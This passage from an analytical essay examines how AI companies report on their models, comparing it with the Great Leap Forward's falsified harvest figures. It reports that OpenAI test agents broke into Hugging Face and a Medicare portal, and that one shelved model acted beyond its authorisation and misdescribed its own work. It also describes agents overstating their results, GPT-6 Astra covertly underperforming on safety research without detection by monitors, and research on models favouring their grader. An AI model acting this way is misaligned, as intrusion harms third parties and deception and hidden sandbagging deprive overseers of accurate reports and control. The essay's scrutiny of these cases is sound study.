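| June | An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, gains access to an Australian Medicare portal |
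| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and expands testing |
| 18 August | It discloses a pause in its largest planned reinforcement learning run and begins rewriting its safety framework |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | It confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
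| 3 October | David Robinson announces his resignation |
| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It then stopped training new models for two weeks, added monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. A spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

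Competition did not prevent these delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A larger pause covered OpenAI's largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI disclosed it, its rival Anthropic had publicly declined to pause, insisting that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on.

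OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety tests. The model was supposed to handle harder tasks with less human help. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, it was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions.

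These were failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably do what its developers and users intended. OpenAI had described alignment tests in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use. It had also promised in May 2025 to let deception block a launch, and now it had shelved a model partly because of how the model reported its own work. A user who gives an agent a long task and reads only its summary depends on that summary being true, much as Beijing depended on the provinces' reports.

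This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. A named official admitted the fault even though doing so hurt the company, which was about to hold its annual developer conference. That makes the admission more credible, as it did with Sanofi and GSK's disclosure about their vaccine. The testing was apparently long enough to find the problem, and the fault never reached the public.

It is still weaker than it first appears. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, so nobody outside knows whether the company would have disclosed it unprompted. Outsiders could not test GPT-6.1 Astra, so the description of its faults is unverified, though unflattering. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a strong new product on sale and lost less by waiting than it would have by holding back GPT-4o in 2024. And after the break-in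 at Hugging Face, releasing a model it knew was deceptive would obviously have risked its reputation.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

Five days after OpenAI confirmed the decision, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he called the culture broken.

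Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He was criticizing "iterative deployment", which Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as the company's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The flattery update is a fair example. OpenAI released the model, noticed the problem within days and restored the old version. Robinson objects that failures become more serious as models become more capable, and restoring an old version cannot undo a break-in at another company.

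Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes a safety staffer who left OpenAI. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next".

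This is testimony, but it is better than anonymous testimony because Robinson put his name to it and had direct knowledge of the reports. As these outlets describe it, he complained about care and pace, not false reporting. That is some evidence that the safety reports were honest, since few people were better placed to know if they weren't. It isn't strong evidence, because if he had alleged false reporting, he would have been accusing himself.

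Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other people who had left OpenAI's safety teams that year, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Departures alone are weak evidence, since people leave jobs for many reasons and those who are content to stay rarely write publicly about it.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. According to Digital Market Reports (2026), the company added that it slows down when needed, and the events of August and September support that last claim. In a policy statement, OpenAI has also committed to advocating international approaches to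 deciding when AI development should slow or stop, but this commitment does not require OpenAI or anyone else to do either.

Robinson and OpenAI could both be right. The company stopped a deceptive model before release, as release tests are meant to do. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any launch decision came up, so a rule about what may ship to customers would not have stopped them. Jain seemed to accept this when she said, as Ray reports, that development also had to be safe inside the company.

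The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had enough time to fix the fault, or it may have accepted a smaller improvement than it first wanted. Outsiders can test the new model for deception, but they cannot measure how much it improved on GPT-6.1 because they never had access to that model.

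## Reports on how far AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to help build better ones. If each model speeds up the work on its successor, outsiders will have less and less time to examine what a company has built before it builds something stronger. The companies hold most of the evidence on how large the speed-up is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several figures in 2026, but it had reasons both to overstate and to understate the speed-up.

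### What Anthropic counts

| Anthropic's figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | The share of new code that Claude wrote instead of a person | Who decided what to build |
| Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024 | The volume of code in the third quarter of 2026 | Whether the extra code was useful |
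| Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026 | Work that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models | Whether people would have rated it the same way |

The code figures come from documents that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, as Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing each line. A company could have AI write 90 per cent of its code this way and still produce the same software as before.

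The 45-fold increase is more impressive but harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has studied what a rise in code implies about research, though some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions. Suppose a project takes one day of coding and one day of other work, such as choosing an experiment and interpreting the result. If coding became instant, an engineer could finish twice as many projects, so the volume of code would only double. Most of the extra code in a 45-fold rise must therefore be code that nobody would have bothered to write before, or longer code for the same job.

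Some of that code is surely useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. But people skip the least promising experiments first, so the extra ones are probably less valuable on average than the ones they already ran.

Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold rise in code output per engineer, which it said almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, according to the news site tokenfeed. A survey of 130 employees put the productivity gain at about fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If the eightfold figure and the later one share a baseline, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold between them, but nobody suggests that research sped up that much in a few months.

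Another of Anthropic's tests came closer to measuring research ability. It compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This improvement is far smaller than the growth in code.

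Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work, up from below 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks, which is reasonable because leading, unlike lines of code, is a matter of judgement. Anthropic left that judgement to its own models. Nothing shows that they were too generous, but the figure is unverified, and people are already extrapolating from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027.

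### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR inside access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

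The public evidence is mostly a composite score. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. METR's main result was that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, meaning that a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
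|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, from all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower figure of 1.4 is hard to interpret. METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. However, its models now solve nearly everything in many of the benchmarks, and a benchmark cannot show that progress is speeding up when every model scores close to 100 per cent.

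METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

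In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emojis on how much the company's best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how people can work twelve times as fast while the company's models improve only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

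Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose better methods used to supply 60 per cent of the progress and computing power 40 per cent. If computing power keeps growing as before, researchers must find better methods about 2.7 times as fast to double the pace of progress, because methods would have to supply 160 per cent of the old total instead of 60 per cent.

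Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays the same, finding methods at 2.7 times the rate takes about 7 (2.7²) times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises her estimate to about 10 because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

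Ten is close to the staff's twelve, and she calls the match surprisingly good. But the calculation depends heavily on how much each input matters. The 7 in the example would fall to about 4 if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, and rise to about 19 if it mattered half as much. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its February risk report, noting that METR's own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

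### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also examined Anthropic's public risk report from August, one of a periodic series that assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic had also written a private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

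A difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. A company can mislead people in this way without reporting a false number.

The number two mattered because Anthropic had built it into its own rules. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July, research reaches a threshold of dramatic acceleration when the company observes or expects two things, as Cotra summarises them:

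1. Its models are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI could plausibly be the cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

A company that sets its own threshold has a reason to report that it is just below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold.

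Anthropic had also changed this threshold shortly before, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among its policy changes since the previous report. It is normal for a company to revise a rule as it learns more, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company is following the rule.

A later estimate had a similar weakness because it gave only a lower bound. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its late-September safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, so the real figure could be two or five.

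### Who gains from a low figure

A large speed-up impresses investors, customers and recruits. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was preparing what might be the largest share sale ever. A large speed-up also supports the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who on 12 September called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors.

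Reporting a small speed-up is more convenient for a company's safety staff and lawyers. It delays the company having to explain why it is carrying on after crossing its own threshold, gives regulators less reason to step in, and avoids alerting competitors to how well a method works. Chinese villages had a similar reason to underreport their grain harvests, since the state would then take less.

Anthropic reported the 45-fold increase in a filing for investors and "not yet by a factor of 2" in a risk report. The two figures measure different things, so both could be correct. But a reader of only the filing would have formed a very different impression from a reader of only the risk report.

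There are innocent explanations for the low figure too. Careful researchers often prefer to claim too little, and Anthropic told METR in private that it suspected its own estimate was too high. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's clearest tests could no longer measure improvement because the models had reached the top of the scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and had a stronger model it did not plan to release. A company trying to hide its progress would be unlikely to have mentioned that model or shown METR the private report.

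### What Anthropic withheld

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could delete any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company deleted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the deletions and whether its findings depended on the deleted material. It listed what it could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

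*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most important conclusion, but readers have to take it on trust because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's reason for the deletions was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the deletions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is believable, because a description of which research methods work best would be valuable to competitors. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is the real one. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would let someone other than Anthropic and METR read the evidence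 without revealing it to rivals.

METR is close to an independent check. It takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access if it criticised the deletions.

METR relied on Anthropic's records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. The records were detailed, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic falsified them, but METR could not have ruled that out.

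Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. In its September post, Anthropic had listed how AI labs allocate computing power as one of three things the public should know about them, and had promised that outside evaluators would monitor such measures.

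### How the threshold came to be met

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met it. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

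Anthropic's policy allows this, because it treats expected acceleration the same as observed acceleration. The wording also let Anthropic accept the conclusion without admitting that its August report was wrong. METR's work probably hastened the announcement, though the only evidence is the timing. The warning in early November came before METR published, but Anthropic must have read METR's findings by then to delete parts of them.

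The correction came about three months after the August report. In 1958, nobody outside China's hierarchy could compare the harvests provinces reported with any true figures they withheld. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private versions, and it published the difference, although Anthropic had the right to remove the private figures.

### AI agents' accounts of their own work

As models do more of the research, they also write more of the reports on it. On 7 October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test of whether AI agents could invent a new way of training models. Researchers had recently found a good method that two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen. Epoch gave the agents the same problem and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. It then compared their improvement with the improvement from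 the human method.

Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol's would have raised it to 51.5 and Fable 5's to 50.2. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

The write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 overstated their results. The models were not necessarily lying, since human researchers also convince themselves that a disappointing experiment worked.

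These poor results are compatible with METR's estimate. METR found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Claude can speed up research a great deal by doing the programming for someone who already has a good idea.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November, reports a different fault. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when asked to do certain safety research. To test whether the purpose of the work mattered, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as research to make models more capable.

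Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which makes it unlikely that the safety tasks were simply harder. Astra did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect the drop in performance.

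The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A company-wide average can also obscure this kind of fault, because it does not show whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

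### The agent and the official

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

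This resembles Prendergast's yes men, who shade their reports towards the boss's opinion because the boss judges them against it. A county official in 1958 also learned that his career depended on the reported harvest rather than the actual one. In each case, the person or model being judged gets better at satisfying the judge, which may have little to do with the work the judge cares about.

However, the officials knew the real size of their harvests, and many inflated the figures because they were afraid. If overconfident reports earn high scores, reinforcement learning could train a model to produce them without fear, and without its developers or the model itself deciding to deceive. Højmark and colleagues also studied a model without safety training, so it is unclear how far the tendency persists in models that companies release.

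GPT-6 Astra fits the analogy poorly. A yes man would have exaggerated his success at the task his employer set, but Astra did less than it could and hid this. That is closer to what Chinese officials accused peasants of when grain was missing. The peasants usually had no grain to hide, whereas OpenAI's comparison shows that Astra could have done better.

Researchers can also test AI agents in ways that nobody could test officials during the Great Leap Forward. OpenAI gave the same model matched tasks under two descriptions, whereas nobody could have asked a county in Henan to report the same harvest separately to its superiors and to a stranger with no stake in the answer. Epoch measured the agents' methods instead of relying on their reports.

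These tests take time, though, and companies want agents partly so that people don't have to redo the agents' work. Anthropic already uses its models to rate how much research Claude leads, and its August risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. If these models rely on other models' descriptions of their work, they could pass on the kind of overstatement that Epoch found. Anthropic could check this with little effort by having people rate 400 randomly chosen pieces of work themselves, which would be enough to estimate the share of research Claude leads to within about four percentage points.

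## AI companies' claims about mathematics, 2025–2026

People can only sample an AI agent's research work, but they can check every step of a mathematical proof, and computers now do most of that checking. Mathematics therefore gives the clearest view of how AI companies' announcements fare when outsiders can easily test them, and one announcement failed such a test in October 2025.

### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

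The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks which are open. In October 2025, OpenAI staff were using GPT-5 to search for answers to them.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. The first post was modest: GPT-5 had dealt with problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems "listed as open" and had made progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned this into "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers echoed him, according to The Decoder.

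Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported on 20 October. "Open" on Bloom's website means only that he knows of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he didn't know about. Yann LeCun of Meta and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, mocked the claim, and Weil deleted his post within days.

Information was distorted on a small scale, without anyone having to lie, when the accurate phrase "listed as open" became the false "previously unsolved" as the news passed to a more senior person. The correction was quick because Bloom, who did not work at OpenAI, knew the list better than anyone there, and because OpenAI's rivals were glad to spread the correction. The overstatement also obscured a result that was useful because mathematicians do lose track of old papers.

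OpenAI was more careful the next time. On 20 May 2026 it announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. OpenAI published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians, including Bloom, alongside the result, according to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

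### The results of 2026

| Date | Who | What they proved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | The unit distance conjecture is false |
| 6 October | OpenAI | Hundreds of results, in 722 papers on 372 open problems |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | The Riemann hypothesis |
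| 24 November | OpenAI | How many steps a Fourier transform needs, in the standard model |
| 2 December | Anthropic | The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no |

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a single year was four.

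The October release was the largest. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems it covered as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9 per cent of them. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

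OpenAI published 372 successes out of 4,000 attempts. This selection does less harm than it would on a leaderboard, where the best of many scores is partly luck, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. Readers need the number of attempts to work out how often the model succeeds, and OpenAI disclosed it.

### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians used to check proofs only by reading them, which is slow. In June 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) described 30 mathematicians gathering at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten problems. Seven of the ten passed.

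Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check whether each step follows from the previous ones. A small program called the kernel does the final checking mechanically, applying the same rules to every proof, regardless of who wrote it.

Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much labour this saves. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its predicted value. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it as code without a written paper. At 100 pages a day, reading it would take almost seven years.

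The Lean community certified it in about a day. As Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out, volunteers confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code, all 17 million lines of it, compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to several separately written checkers.

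The fourth test guards against faults in Lean itself, which had a bug earlier in the year that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his tests on the day of the announcement. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to go through the entire proof. He ran his tests with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same file.

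This is a stronger independent check than any METR or the FDA could carry out, because anyone who doubts the result can run the program again rather than rely on one institution's honesty.

Anthropic used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s, and asked a Lean expert to look at the 13 million lines of code. He recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

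### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what the announcement says. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The statement that this equation has no solution in natural numbers when n is 3 or more looks right, but nobody could prove it in Lean. It is false there because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

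A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. If the author instead required a, b and c to be whole numbers strictly between 0 and 1, there would be no solutions, because no such numbers exist. Lean would accept a very short proof of this, but the proof would show nothing about Fermat's theorem.

OpenAI's October release came with Lean code for about 290 theorems, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena stresses that OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could still have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

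The Riemann hypothesis was easy in this respect, because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Yang–Mills theory was much harder. It describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a rigorous proof that it exists as a mathematical object. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's particles cannot have arbitrarily small mass.

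OpenAI gave the proof to a panel of five outside experts chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Volunteers had dealt with the Riemann hypothesis in a day, but this review took weeks, nearly all of it spent on a question that no computer could answer.

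The committee held back OpenAI's material while it worked, and other scientists objected. On 25 November it released everything it still had and marked each item as unassessed.

### Who deserves the credit?

Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of it first. Lean would not have caught the Erdős mistake either, since the old solutions that GPT-5 found could all have been correct.

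OpenAI had already faced a similar complaint. In September it announced that an AI model had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) urged readers not to forget Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, two Spanish mathematicians who had spent years getting closer to a solution. In its October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations in future releases.

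Some mathematicians recognised their own ideas in that release. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative.

Failing to credit earlier work is unfair to the people who did it and makes the AI look more capable than it is, even though the theorem is true. Finishing a construction that humans had mostly built is a smaller feat than starting from nothing.

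A proof that passes Lean is verified, but Lean does not confirm a company's account of how its model found the proof. OpenAI said each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. That figure is unverified, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results.

### Does it matter?

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies, and computers use it constantly. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n numbers. In October OpenAI proved that slightly fewer are enough. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes the new exponent on the logarithm as 0.9999999999999 instead of 1. For a million numbers, that would save far less than one step out of roughly 20 million.

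On 24 November OpenAI proved the full result, which Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. In the standard model, which allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, the Fourier transform takes about n√(log n) steps, and no method can do better. For a million numbers that is 4 or 5 million steps. This count leaves out constant factors, which could cancel the gain on a real computer.

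Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expected uses to follow once people understood the ideas, and thought that anyone who harped on their absence had misunderstood how mathematics progresses. He may be right, but a proof checker can't show which of 372 results will be useful. Even Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of open problems for measuring AI, relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank the problems by significance.

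In the invariant subspace problem, a small difference in a statement can decide whether a result is important. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that any linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions keeps at least one line in place. For decades mathematicians asked whether transformations of a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, always keep some smaller space in place. Claude built a transformation that does not.

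Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. If Anthropic's code had been about Banach spaces, the company would have repeated OpenAI's mistake of October 2025 and announced something already known. Go Check Yourself, a small independent site, checked for this. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the statement is about Hilbert spaces and that the proof passed three checkers.

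### Rivalry with a referee

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard throughout, but the results were real. Alpöge announced the Riemann hypothesis result on 20 November. According to Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026), Anthropic released a proof three days later of a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for the most famous question in their field. OpenAI's Fourier result followed within a day.

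Proof checkers may not be the only reason for this, since the models had also improved enormously. In October 2025 OpenAI's staff had only ten rediscovered papers to report, and an incentive to exaggerate what they showed. A year later the company had results that were impressive when reported accurately.

Few other claims about AI can be checked in the same way. Such a check requires an exact statement, fully public evidence and a test that a stranger can repeat. Claims about software come closest, because anyone with the code can run it, but someone still has to decide whether the tests cover what users need. Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe to release" as a theorem. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim about how much AI speeds up its research in this way, because the company keeps most of the evidence private.

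Companies can also train models on problems that a computer marks automatically, and it is much harder for a model to get a bad answer past a proof checker than past a person rating its responses. AI may therefore have improved faster in mathematics than in work that is harder to check, and if so, its record in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it does that other work.

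## AI targets set by governments and company executives

Governments and company executives often set AI targets that are not defined precisely enough for a computer to check, as it can check a proof, and then rely on the people below them to report progress. This is closer in structure to the Great Leap Forward than a race between rival labs is, because someone at the top picks a number and sends it down a hierarchy.

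An AI target set by a government or company executive can lead people to report progress that has not happened, or to waste money while reporting accurately. For example, a county might build a data centre nobody needs and truthfully announce its size.

### China's 70 per cent

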